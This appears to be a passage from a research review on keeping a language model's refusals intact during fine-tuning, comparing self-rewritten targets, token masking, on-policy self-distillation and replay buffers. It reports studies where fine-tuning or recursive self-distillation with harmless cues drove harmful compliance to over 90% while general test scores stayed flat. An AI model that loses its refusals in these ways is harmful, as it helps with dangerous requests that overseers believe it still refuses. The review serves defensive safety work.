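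| Task data | Plain, original answers | Plain, rewritten | Loss recovered | With suffixes, original answers | With suffixes, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 82.12% | 87.12% | 28% | 54.81% | 65.58% |
| MagiCoder (code) | 96.73% | 97.88% | 37% | 83.65% | 88.65% |
| OpenHermes (mixed) | 91.54% | 95.96% | 53% | 61.54% | 87.50% |
| OpenFunctions (function calls) | 98.27% | 99.23% | 62% | 87.31% | 94.42% |
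| LIMA (mixed) | 81.35% | 94.42% | 71% | 58.08% | 78.08% |
| Alpaca (mixed) | 86.54% | 96.15% | 72% | 52.69% | 86.15% |
| Dolly (mixed) | 81.73% | 96.35% | 81% | 26.54% | 72.69% |

Rewriting helped on every dataset, but it never restored the starting level on plain requests. The percentages fit a test of 520 requests. On that count, the model gave one unsafe response before fine-tuning, 93 after ordinary training on GSM8K, and 67 after training on the rewritten version. (The Dolly figure could be slightly higher. A comparison of two wordings of the rewriting prompt gives 96.35% for one and 97.31% for the other.)

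The arithmetic model may have recovered so poorly because its rewritten answers stay close to the dataset's wording and so keep much of the unfamiliar text. It also trained on roughly nine times as many examples as the Dolly model, counting repeats, because Yang and colleagues made five passes over all of GSM8K but only two over 2,000 Dolly examples.

Rewriting also helped when they trained all the weights on GSM8K instead of using LoRA (84.6% safe without rewriting, 88.5% with it), and on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 (94.4% without, 97.3% with). Llama-3-8B fell from 95.6% to 88.9% after ordinary training on function calls, but only to 92.1% with rewriting.

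All these figures come from keyword searches, which may overstate the benefit of rewriting, because a model trained on its own wording is more likely to keep the stock refusal phrases on the keyword list. Keyword searches can also count a compliant answer as a refusal. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) describes a 1.7-billion-parameter model that began by refusing to list tools for harvesting email addresses and then gave information about them. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, which is probably right because Fraser and colleagues, using a classifier, also found that a model lost less safety when it trained on its own answers.

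Yang and colleagues didn't measure over-refusal. The rewritten data contain no added refusals, so there is little reason to expect new unwanted refusals. But a model that keeps its old refusals probably keeps the unwanted ones too, and Llama-2-7B-Chat had many unwanted refusals before fine-tuning.

Rewriting did little harm to performance on the task. Arithmetic accuracy rose from 29.4% to 34.4% with rewriting and to 31.9% without it, while code accuracy was slightly lower with rewriting (18.3% against 18.9%). Rewriting had a much larger effect on general helpfulness. Before training, GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model 66.0% of the time. This fell to 23.4% after ordinary training on GSM8K, but was 66.7% with rewriting. Rewriting therefore restored all of the measured helpfulness but little more than a quarter of the lost safety, which is a good reason not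 to treat scores for general ability as evidence about refusals.

As Yang and colleagues raised the proportion of rewritten answers, the model forgot less and its weights moved less from their starting point. Training on more examples increased both forgetting and weight movement. They report these results only as plots, but the first trend suggests that a partly rewritten dataset gives partial protection, which matters because models often fail to produce a usable rewrite.

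### The tokens the model finds improbable

*Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) argues that self-written answers help because they contain fewer high-perplexity tokens. A token's perplexity is 1/p, where p is the probability the model gave it, so high-perplexity tokens add the most to the cross-entropy loss. For Llama-3-8B, the original answers in MBPP, a set of Python exercises, had an average perplexity of 4.83. The average fell to 1.69 when the model rewrote those answers, and to 1.16 when it wrote its own without a reference and the researchers kept correct ones.

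If improbable tokens do the damage, removing them from the loss should work as well as rewriting. Wu and colleagues tested this by masking every token with a perplexity above 2.5, which means a probability below 0.4. Masked tokens stay in the text but don't count towards the loss. This removed 20% to 24% of the tokens. The table shows the percentage change in each model's scores after training on MBPP, first on four or so tasks outside the training data and then on MBPP itself:

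| Training targets | Llama-3-8B, other tasks | Llama-3-8B, MBPP | Gemma-2-2B, other tasks | Gemma-2-2B, MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset's answers | −34.7% | −2.2% | −38.2% | −21.8% |
| Rewritten answers | −5.3% | −9.6% | −3.2% | −4.7% |
| Model's own correct answers | +3.1% | +1.6% | −8.1% | +5.7% |
| Dataset's answers, improbable tokens masked | −0.2% | +3.2% | +0.4% | 0.0% |

Masking improbable tokens nearly eliminated the forgetting, but the choice of tokens explains only part of that. Masking a random quarter of the tokens reduced Gemma's performance loss on other tasks from 38.2% to 8.6%, and masking the most probable quarter reduced it to 7.9%. Masking the improbable tokens removed the remaining loss and preserved performance on MBPP much better.

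The baseline also seems poorly tuned, since ordinary training on MBPP made both models worse at MBPP. With a learning rate 200 times smaller, ordinary training improved Llama's MBPP score by 1.3% and lowered its performance on other tasks by only 1.6%. Masking still did slightly better at that rate. The token-level account is plausible, but a developer should try a lower learning rate before concluding that the data need rewriting.

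Wu and colleagues measured refusals, with GPT-4.1 as judge, and found that ordinary training hardly reduced them. Gemma refused 98.5% of AdvBench requests before training, 98.8% after ordinary training on MBPP and 98.7% after training with masking. The ordinarily trained models in this test also lost less than 2% of their performance on other tasks, far less than those in the table above. The test therefore can't show whether masking preserves refusals when training does serious damage.

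Masking would be worth testing on data such as Samsum or Dolly, where fine-tuning does weaken refusals. It should remove many of the unfamiliar opening tokens that Qi and colleagues suspect of causing this. But it could also remove what the developer wants to teach, such as a new product name or an unusual output format, because the model assigns those tokens low probability too.

### Training a model to rewrite better

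A rewrite can look natural while the reference answer is in the prompt and still be something the model would rarely write from the question alone. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Patch the Distribution Mismatch*, address this by training the rewriter with reinforcement learning. They freeze the original model and add a LoRA adapter, which learns to produce better rewrites. For each question, the rewriter produces ten candidates, and each candidate earns the reward

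r = C × (1 + λ₁N + λ₂D).

C is 1 if the candidate passes a correctness check and 0 otherwise, and an incorrect candidate gets no reward, however high its N. A script checks the final answer, and if that is right, a second language model checks the reasoning. N measures how probable the candidate is when the frozen model sees only the question. D rewards candidates that differ in meaning from the others, so that the rewrites don't all follow one template. The two λ values weight N and D.

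The trained rewriter then produces one response per task example. As in Yang and colleagues' method, a response that fails the check gives way to the dataset's answer. Wang and colleagues used 50,000 mathematics problems to train the rewriter and another 50,000 for the fine-tuning itself. The table shows average accuracy on mathematics and on three general tests of knowledge and reasoning:

| Fine-tuning targets | Llama-3.2-3B, mathematics | Llama-3.2-3B, general | Mistral-7B, mathematics | Mistral-7B, general |
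|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 18.9% | 45.2% | 10.6% | 40.5% |
| Dataset's answers | 21.8% | 37.3% | 15.4% | 32.8% |
| Rewritten with a fixed prompt | 19.8% | 40.3% | 13.8% | 35.4% |
| Written by the trained rewriter | 21.1% | 43.2% | 16.5% | 37.6% |

The fixed prompt reduced forgetting but lost much of the mathematical gain. The trained rewriter did better on both measures. Most of its protection against forgetting came from the term N. Without it, Llama's general score fell from 43.2% to 39.4%, below the fixed-prompt result.

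The trained rewriter's answers also passed the correctness check more often, at 75.0% on Llama-3.2-3B compared with 66.3% for the fixed prompt. On the smallest model, with one billion parameters, only 53.4% of fixed-prompt rewrites passed. A developer who uses Yang and colleagues' method on a small model and a hard task may therefore train on the original answers for nearly half of the examples. Those are probably the answers furthest from what the model would write.

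A rewriter trained only on mathematics also worked on logic puzzles and medical questions. On the medical task, Llama's general score dropped by 4.4% of its starting value, compared with 21.3% after ordinary fine-tuning. But each new base model needs its own rewriter.

Wang and colleagues did not measure refusals. They warn that automatic rewriting can preserve or introduce errors and biases from the model, the judge or the source data. They recommend inspecting the rewritten data before high-stakes use and keeping suitable evaluation, monitoring and safety controls in place. This advice is sensible because N rewards text that is natural for the frozen model, and no part of the reward concerns safety.

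### Letting the student write during training

Rewritten answers are fixed before training starts, but the model changes during training. On-policy self-distillation instead uses text the current model has just written. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) also call their version self-distillation fine-tuning in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, so SDFT now refers to two methods.

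The same model acts as both student and teacher. The student is given only the question and writes a response. The teacher is given the question and the dataset's answer as a demonstration. At each position in the student's response, the teacher computes its own probabilities for the next token. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

If x is the question, c the demonstration and y a response that the student wrote, the loss is

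L = KL(student(·|x) ‖ teacher(·|x, c)) = E[log student(y|x) − log teacher(y|x, c)],

where the average is over the student's own responses. Minimising this is the same as reinforcement learning with a reward for responses that become more probable once the model has seen the demonstration. In practice, Shenfeld and colleagues got better results by reversing the divergence at each token. If Pₜ and Tₜ are the student's and teacher's next-token distributions at position t, they minimise the sum of KL(Tₜ ‖ Pₜ) over the response.

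The car-washing problem shows how this works. Suppose the student has written that Lisa earned $30 and is about to give Tommy's share. It gives "15" a probability of 0.3 and "30" a probability of 0.7. The teacher has seen the worked answer and gives them 0.95 and 0.05. The divergence at this token is

0.95 × ln(0.95/0.3) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.7) ≈ 0.96,

which pushes the student strongly towards "15". At the surrounding words, student and teacher mostly agree, so the divergence is close to zero and the student's style hardly changes. Ordinary fine-tuning would train the model to reproduce every word of the dataset's answer.

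The method depends on the teacher being both correct and close to the original model. Shenfeld and colleagues checked both conditions on a task of choosing the right software tool. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42% of the examples without the demonstration and all of them with it. With the demonstration, its KL divergence from the original model was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model after ordinary fine-tuning.

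The results also depend on which weights the teacher uses. A frozen copy of the original model gave stable training but weaker results, because it didn't incorporate what the student had learned. Using the student's current weights made training unstable. The researchers therefore used a running average of the student's weights, which moves 1% to 5% of the way towards the current weights after each update.

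They fine-tuned the same Qwen model on three tasks and measured forgetting with six general tests, on which it averaged 65.5% at the start:

| Task | New task, ordinary | New task, on-policy | General tests, ordinary | General tests, ordinary plus repair | General tests, on-policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry questions | 66.2% | 70.2% | 53.4% | 60.2% | 64.5% |
| Tool use | 63.2% | 70.6% | 56.0% | 63.7% | 65.4% |
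| Medical questions | 35.5% | 40.2% | 60.2% | 62.6% | 65.4% |

Models trained on-policy learned each task better and forgot almost nothing on average. The one noticeable loss was in the chemistry model's score for following precise instructions, which fell from 74.3% to 66.8%. Ordinary training cut that score much further, to 35.3%.

The repair stage in the table comes after ordinary fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model writes responses to general prompts, and the original model supplies the target probabilities. This is close to replay, except that the fine-tuned model writes new text each time. The stage recovered much but not all of the lost ability.

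Shenfeld and colleagues also trained the student on answers written in advance by the teacher that sees the demonstrations, which is close to what Yang and colleagues did. This beat ordinary fine-tuning on the tool task but fell short of on-policy training, which uses the student's current output, even when the student matched the teacher's full probabilities instead of copying its text. So good rewritten answers account for some of the gain, and training on the student's current output adds to it.

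The six general tests cover knowledge, common sense, truthfulness, code and following instructions, and include no harmful requests. Because the model diverges little from the original, its refusals are likely better preserved, but Yang and colleagues' GSM8K result is a reason not to assume that refusals recover as well as everything else.

### Where on-policy self-distillation fails

The teacher can help only if the model learns well from a demonstration in its prompt. On the chemistry task, the three-billion-parameter Qwen did worse with on-policy training than with ordinary fine-tuning, while the seven-billion-parameter model did four points better and the 14-billion-parameter model seven points better. Students also picked up phrases from the teacher such as "Based on the text", even though their own prompts contained no such text. Ignoring the loss on the first few tokens suppressed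 these phrases.

Zhu, An and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found a more serious failure, in which on-policy self-distillation made a model less accurate on the tasks it was trained on. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct separately on tool use and three sets of science questions. Its average accuracy on these tasks was 48.0% before training, 70.5% after ordinary fine-tuning and 41.4% after on-policy self-distillation. They suggest that the student's early attempts are often wrong, and that a teacher reading a wrong attempt gives a noisy signal.

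This failure also affects how to read results on forgetting, because a method can look excellent at preventing forgetting without teaching the task. After on-policy training on tool use, the same Llama model averaged 65.98% on five general tests, exactly as it had before training, but its accuracy on tool use had fallen from 52.6% to 35.1%.

Zhu and colleagues also consider the on-policy method weak at teaching facts the model has never seen. Shenfeld and colleagues reported the opposite when they taught Qwen about natural disasters from 2025. It answered 89% of questions fully correctly, compared with 80% after ordinary fine-tuning. The results may differ because the teacher in the disaster experiment had the source article as well as the answer. Performance fell when the researchers withheld either one.

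Zhu and colleagues' alternative avoids generating text. The student and teacher are both given the dataset's answer, and the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities at each token of the answer. This raised the Llama model's average on the new tasks to 71.1% but did little to protect its other abilities. After tool-use training, the general score was 64.8%, compared with 64.0% for ordinary fine-tuning. The student still trains on text the model didn't write, although the targets are probabilities rather than single tokens. Zhu and colleagues also measured only general abilities.

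Reasoning models have a different problem. In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) trained five reasoning models on mathematics, with full solutions as demonstrations, and all five became less accurate on three sets of competition problems. For example, Qwen3-4B fell from 59.1% to 53.4%, and OLMo-7B-Think from 61.2% to 60.4%.

Showing the teacher the solution seems to cause the drop in accuracy. A larger Qwen teacher that didn't see the solution raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy from 37.2% to 39.2%, but the same teacher lowered it to 35.0% when it saw the solution. Giving the teacher only the final answer did less harm than giving it the full working.

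Kaur and colleagues think that a teacher model that is given the solution trains the student to reconsider less. A reasoning model often writes "wait" or "maybe" before it checks a step or tries another approach. A teacher with the solution doesn't need to do either, so it gives these words a low probability, and the student learns to use them less. With solutions in the prompt, the median share of positions where the model had several plausible ways to continue fell from about 8.3% to 3.5%. The trained models still did well with a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens per answer, but their performance suffered when the limit was 38,000 because they no longer made good use of the extra tokens.

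Reasoning models don't always get worse, though. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter OLMo reasoning model on medical questions and raised its accuracy from 31.2% to 43.7%. They tested it on the task it had just learned, while Kaur and colleagues tested on difficult problems where long deliberation helps, and did not measure refusals. A reasoning model may recognise a disguised harmful request only when it reconsiders, so suppressing that reconsideration could weaken refusals too, but this is speculation.

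Khamis, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *iSDFT*, limit how far the teacher can pull the student at each token. Their target distribution is proportional to

P(v)^(1−λ) × T(v)^λ,

where P(v) and T(v) are the student's and teacher's probabilities for token v. With λ = 0 the target is the student's own distribution, and with λ = 1 it is the teacher's. In the car-washing example, λ = 0.5 would give "15" a target probability of about 0.74 instead of 0.95. The developer doesn't set λ directly. The method fixes how much of the teacher's information the target must contain, then finds the λ that achieves this at each token.

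Many small steps can still add up to a large change, so the loss includes a second term, μ × KL(original model ‖ student), which penalizes the student for diverging from a frozen copy of the original. Across four models and two tasks, students trained this way learned the task better than those trained with Shenfeld and colleagues' version in seven of eight cases and equally well in the other. On the general tests, 73% of their scores stayed within half a point of the original model's, compared with 52% for the best alternative method. Khamis and colleagues also report gains in mathematics and coding, but they report no results on refusals.

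The second term penalises drift from the aligned model, but only on responses to task questions. This should help preserve refusals, though the model's answers to harmful requests can still change while its behaviour on chemistry questions stays close to what it was.

### What rewriting can't do, and whether replay can fill the gap

Every method here works on the task data, which usually contain no refusals. At best, such a method stops fine-tuning from doing harm. Unlike replay with corrected refusals, it can't directly restore a refusal that disappears anyway or correct a model that was unsafe to begin with. It also depends on what the model can already do with help. If the model can't restate an answer correctly, or can't follow a demonstration, its own responses won't be useful training data.

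The methods also differ in cost:

| Method | Text the model has to generate | Reported cost | Were refusals measured? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting with a fixed prompt | One response per task example | 29 to 39 minutes of GPU time on MBPP or MATH | Yes, by keywords |
| Masking improbable tokens | None | 5 to 8 minutes on the same datasets | Yes, but ordinary training had barely changed them |
| Trained rewriter | Ten candidates per example in training, then one response | About 38 GPU-hours to train the 3B rewriter, 1.5 to rewrite | No |
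| On-policy self-distillation | A new response for every example in every pass | 2.5 times the compute and 4 times the time of ordinary fine-tuning | No |
| Matching the teacher on the dataset's answers | None | No figure for comparison | No |

Combining one of these methods with replay is the obvious next step for a developer worried about refusals, but no published experiment seems to have tested target rewriting with and without a buffer of refusals. A good test would train on the original answers and on the rewritten ones, each with no buffer, a small buffer and a larger one, and measure ASR, over-refusal and the task score for each run. If rewriting prevents part of the damage, the small buffer should be enough to keep the model's refusals with rewritten answers, even where it isn't with the original ones.

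Such a test would have to control for answer length. Rewritten answers are often longer, which shrinks the refusals' share of the training tokens. Without the control, rewriting could appear to weaken replay even if it doesn't.

*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) comes closest to a combination by applying on-policy self-distillation to harmful requests. The student sees only the request, while the teacher, a frozen copy of the starting model, is also told that the request is harmful and that it should refuse briefly and clearly. The gains depended on how often this instruction turned a harmful answer into a refusal, so the method may help less if earlier training has badly damaged the model's safety. That suggests using the aligned model from before the new fine-tuning as the teacher, rather than the weakened model that results from it.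 Llama Guard both filtered the data and judged the results, which leaves the same doubt as GR-SAP's use of WildGuard.

*EOPSA* (2026) also covers harmless requests. It instructs the teacher to help directly with these, without refusing or adding warnings. For harmful requests, it instructs the teacher to work out the intent, refuse, and offer constructive guidance only where that is safe. This is the on-policy counterpart of a replay buffer that mixes refusals with helpful answers to harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

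A developer could put all three kinds of prompt in the same batches. The teacher's prompt would include a demonstration for each task question, an instruction to refuse for each harmful request, and an instruction to help for each harmless look-alike. The student would generate every response it trains on. Its refusals would therefore change as it trains, whereas a fixed buffer repeats the same ones in every pass. Nobody seems to have tried this while teaching a model an unrelated task, and it would still require generating text throughout training.

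## Whether self-generated data drifts over repeated rounds

A developer who fine-tunes a model repeatedly has to decide which version of it writes the safety data for each new round. The simplest choice is to have the original aligned model write the data once, as in the method of Fang and colleagues, and reuse it in every later round. Alternatively, the latest model can rewrite the answers before each round so that they match the way it writes now. In on-policy self-distillation, the developer also has to choose whether to keep the teacher frozen or update its weights as the student learns.

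If a frozen model generates the data, its errors don't grow from round to round. But if the latest model generates the data, a refusal that has turned into partial compliance becomes a training target. This makes the next model more likely to comply, and that model then generates the data for the following round. When the teacher is updated during training, this loop can repeat hundreds of times in a single run.

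Suppose each rewriting independently corrupts 2% of the examples that are still sound, and corrupted examples stay corrupted unless repaired. Without repairs, the corrupted share after n rounds is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, or about 18% after ten rounds. With a frozen generator, errors are introduced only once, so the share stays at 2%. Even a filter that repairs only half of all the bad examples after each rewriting makes the corrupted share level off at about 2%.

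Real errors are unlikely to be independent. A model trained on bad answers will probably write more of them, and a filter that misses one kind of bad answer will tend to miss it every time.

### Fresh answers and stored answers

*Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Self-Synthesized Rehearsal* (Huang, Cui and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early method of this kind. The original base model is given two examples of an earlier task and generates similar ones. The base model is used for this step because fine-tuning tends to damage a model's ability to follow examples in its prompt. The latest model then replaces the answers with its own, and a clustering step selects typical examples to replay.

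The researchers trained Llama-2-7b-chat on five tasks in sequence and scored its answers by their overlap with reference answers. The final average was 32.3 without replay, 50.5 when they replayed a tenth of the real data, and 52.6 when they replayed the same amount of self-generated data, compared with 52.8 for training on all five tasks at once. In a test with the base Llama 2 model, they kept the real questions and replaced only the answers. Answers from the latest model worked better than those stored in the dataset.

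In Huang and colleagues' method, the model writes the replay data for each task just after learning it, and later rounds reuse those examples unchanged, so answers aren't repeatedly rewritten. One experiment tried to preserve Alpaca-7B's general abilities using replay data that Alpaca-7B had generated itself. After five new tasks, its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo was 19.7% with replay and 8.8% without, compared with 21.1% at the start. The generator was effectively frozen, and this is the closest of their experiments to safety replay. They didn't measure refusals, though they warn that the generated data might contain unsafe content.

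In *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) rewrite the buffer after every task. The latest model answers questions from all earlier tasks, and the highest-scoring answers join the next task's training data. The score is either the task's own accuracy measure or the average log-probability the model gives the answer's tokens.

They trained three models with seven or eight billion parameters on eight tasks. The table shows how many points Qwen2.5-7B lost on earlier tasks, on average, by the end of the sequence. Buffer sizes are relative to the new task's data:

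| Replayed answers | 1% buffer | 10% buffer |
|---|---|---|
| Stored dataset answers | 4.27 | 1.37 |
| Fresh answers, best by task score | 2.29 | 0.65 |
| Fresh answers, best by the model's own confidence | 2.08 | not reported |
| Fresh answers, worst by task score | not reported | 3.47 |

Without replay, the loss was 13.93 points. The paper's abstract cites the result for low-scoring answers as evidence that the source of the answers matters as well as their quality. But the same model wrote the best and the worst answers, so the gap between 0.65 and 3.47 must come from the filter, and fresh answers helped only when the filter kept the good ones.

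These results need replicating. With a 1% buffer, the reported average accuracy is 2.9 points higher with fresh answers than with stored ones on Qwen2.5, and 3.6 points higher on Llama-3.1-8B. But averaging the eight task scores in the same table gives gaps of only 0.6 and 0.9 points. With the confidence filter, all eight scores on Qwen3-8B are exactly 2.58 points higher than those on Qwen2.5, a pattern that separate training runs would not produce. The table doesn't give each task's score just after training, so readers can't recalculate the forgetting figures.

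On one set of arithmetic problems, Qwen2.5 scored 59.6% when the confidence filter chose the answers, 65.0% with stored answers, and 67.7% when the task's own measure chose the answers. Chen and colleagues explain that the filter lets through fluent but wrong answers that the model is confident in. A model that has begun to comply with some harmful requests may also be confident when it complies, so a safety buffer needs a check on what the answers contain. No one has tested this, because the eight tasks include no harmful requests.

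The mathematical argument bounds how far replay moves the model in a single training step, measured on earlier prompts, so it guarantees little about drift over many rounds.

### Updating the teacher

Shenfeld and colleagues found that training was unstable with a fully updated teacher, which they attribute to a feedback loop that amplifies small random changes. With their running-average teacher, a single model learned three tasks in sequence and kept its earlier skills, whereas ordinary fine-tuning damaged each skill once training moved to the next task.

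Guo, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *When Should the Teacher Move?*, compared several update schedules on Qwen3-8B. The student answered chemistry questions, and the teacher also saw feedback on the answers. These are the model's accuracies on test questions:

| How the teacher's weights change | After 100 steps | After 300 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Copied from the student every 2 steps | 22.5% | not reported |
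| Copied every 50 steps | 75.5% | 0% |
| Running average, moving 4% per step | 71.3% | 71.3% |
| Frozen | 69.7% | not reported |
| Copied only after passing checks | not reported | 80.6% |

When the teacher copied the student at every step, responses grew so long that Guo and colleagues had to stop the run after 16 steps. Copying every 50 steps looked best at first, but the model collapsed at step 189. They think the teacher made a scheduled copy while the student was in a bad state, then kept reinforcing that state.

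Their remedy keeps the teacher frozen for a minimum number of steps, then copies the student into it only if the student's average reward has risen since the last copy and its longest responses aren't too far above the average length. In the run with copies every two steps, unusually long responses appeared about 12 steps before the collapse, so they may be a useful warning.

Even a slowly updated teacher can make the model worse. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026), a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model did worse when its teacher was a running average updated by 5% per step than when the teacher was frozen. The student grew more confident and wrote shorter answers, and the updated teacher then reinforced both tendencies.

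*One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of on-policy self-distillation, found very few experiments that hold the teacher's extra context fixed while comparing update schedules. Freezing the teacher limits how much the student can improve, but this limit should matter less for refusals, because the aim is mostly to keep behaviour the aligned model already has.

### Progressive misalignment

The strongest evidence that repeated self-training can destroy refusals is in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026). The researchers trained Qwen3 14B and Phi-4 14B on the models' own answers to 20 harmful requests. According to the paper, both models began by refusing or safely answering all 20.

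In the most damaging version, the teacher receives a request with a harmless cue, such as "Excellent" or "I like Owls", and generates an answer. The student is the same model without the cue, and it learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each token of that answer. After every update, the updated model becomes the teacher and generates the next answer.

With "Excellent" as the cue, compliance with the harmful requests in SORRY-Bench rose from 26% to 94% on Phi-4 and from 31% to 97% on Qwen. This took four passes through the 20 training requests for Phi-4 and six for Qwen, or 80 and 120 updates. None of the training requests appears in the test. In a second version, where the student wrote the answers and the teacher supplied only the target probabilities, compliance reached 47% to 57% with the same cue. Scores for arithmetic and following instructions didn't fall, so a developer who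 tested only general abilities would not have noticed the rise in compliance.

The researchers ruled out models that often produced broken text, then chose the training pass with the highest harm scores on a separate set of questions, so the figures show how bad the effect can get rather than where a typical run would end. A few of Phi-4's starting answers, printed in the appendix, also partly help with the request. Qwen's are nearly all flat refusals, yet its compliance rose just as much.

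With the control cue, "Do not help with my request", harmful compliance fell or stayed close to its starting level, so recursion alone doesn't always weaken refusals. But the dangerous cues don't ask for compliance, and adding them to a request before training left compliance about the same or lowered it. Even encouraging feedback from a simulated user who was told to accept refusals raised Qwen's compliance from 31% to as much as 64%.

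Random harmless prompts caused no misalignment in preliminary runs, though the paper gives no figures for these. Misalignment did occur when the researchers selected harmless prompts for their likely effect on refusals, with compliance rising to as much as 83% on Qwen and 70% on Phi-4. The researchers also reversed their selection method to find 20 harmless prompts that should be safe to train on. Qwen's compliance fell slightly, but Phi-4's rose from 26% to 55% when the teacher wrote the answers. Prompts chosen for safety should do no worse than random ones, so this rise makes the preliminary finding about random prompts less reassuring.

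Mixing harmless prompts with the harmful ones gave little protection. The researchers kept the total at 20 and varied the proportions, again with "Excellent" as the cue. The table shows compliance on SORRY-Bench:

| Training prompts | Phi-4, teacher writes | Phi-4, student writes | Qwen3, teacher writes | Qwen3, student writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 26.1% | 26.1% | 31.1% | 31.1% |
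| 15 harmful, 5 harmless | 99.3% | 79.3% | 88.3% | 48.6% |
| 10 harmful, 10 harmless | 93.5% | 98.3% | 83.6% | 48.1% |
| 5 harmful, 15 harmless | 89.6% | 74.9% | 71.7% | 14.0% |

Five harmful prompts were enough in three of the four cases. Each result comes from one training run, and the learning rates varied, so the exception may not be reliable.

The damage was greater in larger models. Across Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, the smallest became slightly safer, while the largest model's rate of complying with harmful requests rose by 64 percentage points. Smaller models started out more compliant, which left less room for an increase. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also note that larger models respond more strongly to their prompts, so a cue probably changes the teacher more. Most replay experiments used models of eight billion parameters or fewer, so they may understate the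 risk of a similar loop in larger ones.

### Why the recursion matters

The researchers suspect that the cue slightly changes the probabilities of an answer's first tokens, and that these changes add up over rounds. Their measurements on Qwen fit this explanation: the KL divergence between the starting and trained models grew during training and was concentrated in the first few tokens, which largely determine whether a model refuses.

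In another toy calculation, a frozen teacher limits the drift to a single step. Suppose a model starts its answer with a refusal 99% of the time, so its log-odds of refusing are ln(0.99/0.01), or about 4.6, and the cue lowers them by 0.1. A student that matches a frozen teacher ends at 4.5, a refusal rate of 98.9%, however long it trains. If the student becomes the next teacher, the cue lowers the log-odds by another 0.1 each round, and after 46 rounds the model refuses only half the time. The real process must be less regular, because the cues didn't raise compliance at the start.

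Two further experiments support this account. In one, the researchers used ordinary fine-tuning to train the starting models on the 20 answers the teacher wrote first. In the other, they repeated the distillation with a teacher frozen at its starting weights. Compliance didn't rise in either experiment, and fell slightly after ordinary fine-tuning. The harm therefore seems to require a teacher that changes with the student.

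### How far this applies to replay

A fixed buffer written by the aligned model closely resembles the data in those two safe experiments, and it normally contains no cue, so progressive misalignment is a weak argument against writing replay data once and reusing it. The experiments show only that this kind of training doesn't destroy refusals by itself. Because the models weren't also trained on an unrelated task, it remains unclear whether a fixed buffer would preserve refusals through a long sequence of fine-tuning.

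Having the latest model rewrite its refusals before each round is riskier, though this still lacks an important part of the dangerous procedure. Without extra context, training the model on its own answers doesn't push it in any particular direction on average, so drift would have to come from the task data, chance or the filter. The bigger problem is that if the latest model has stopped refusing some requests, its new answers can't restore those refusals unless a filter catches and corrects those answers.

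A developer may also tell the generator to refuse, as several methods do to correct unsafe answers. The results with the control cue suggest that repeating this wouldn't raise compliance. But it could gradually raise over-refusal, because each round would start from a more cautious model. Abdel Sadek and colleagues didn't test whether it does.

On-policy self-distillation on task data has both an updated teacher and extra context, usually a worked answer. Its prompts are normally harmless, which should lower the risk, but the results for selected prompts show that harmless content can still make a model less safe. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) also provides some evidence of gradual decline in models that train themselves to become more capable. Every model tested became less safe after training on data it had generated, and safety kept falling as self-training continued. Those models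 weren't replaying refusals, so the results are evidence that self-training needs protection, but weaker evidence about whether replay provides it.

### Keeping the original data

Researchers call the general problem model collapse, in which generative models get worse as each generation trains on more output from earlier ones. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) includes repeated fine-tuning of a pretrained model in this definition. Collapse tends to remove rare outputs and reduce variety. A replay buffer might therefore first lose its refusals of unusual or disguised requests, and a small safety test could easily miss that loss.

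Much depends on what happens to the old data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) analyses a series of linear models, each trained on data from earlier ones. If each new dataset replaces the last, the error grows in proportion to the number of rounds, n. If each dataset joins all the earlier ones, including the original real data, the error grows in proportion to

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²,

which never exceeds about 1.64. Using ever larger synthetic datasets while discarding the old ones isn't enough, because the error then grows with log n.

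As data accumulate, the original data's share of the total shrinks, falling to one eleventh after ten additions of equal size. *Position* (2025), which examines conflicting claims about model collapse, explains that keeping a constant share of real data is sufficient to prevent collapse but not necessary. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) summarises earlier work in which stability also depends on how good the first model was and how the amount of training data changes.

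These results concern prediction error and variety, so they don't show how many refusals to keep. They do support keeping the original refusals permanently and adding new ones beside them. A buffer that grows every round could cause more over-refusal, so a developer might fix its size at, for example, 500 examples and reserve half for the originals. Someone should check the originals first, because any mistakes in them would also be kept permanently.

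*When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) finds that selecting synthetic data by narrow criteria removes the variety that repeated training needs. For instance, a filter that accepts only stock phrases would gradually remove refusals that explain the danger or suggest a safer alternative.

Clean data doesn't stop the weights from drifting. *SIGMA* (2026) separates drift in the data from drift in the weights by comparing models that restart from the same base model in every round with models that continue from the previous round's weights. As a safeguard, a developer could restart from the aligned model for each update and train on all the task data so far. This takes more compute each time, but it prevents weight changes from carrying over between rounds.

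### Checks for each round

A frozen buffer is the safer default. Fresh answers may still be worthwhile if the model's style has changed so much that the old refusals have become unfamiliar. The latest model could then reword each stored refusal, and the developer could keep the original whenever the new version fails a check. None of these studies tested that combination on refusals, so it needs the following checks at least as much as the other methods do:

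1. Save the aligned model, its original buffer and every later model. Compare each new model with the aligned one as well as with its predecessor. Otherwise, a rule that allows ASR to rise by two points per round would allow 20 points over ten rounds.
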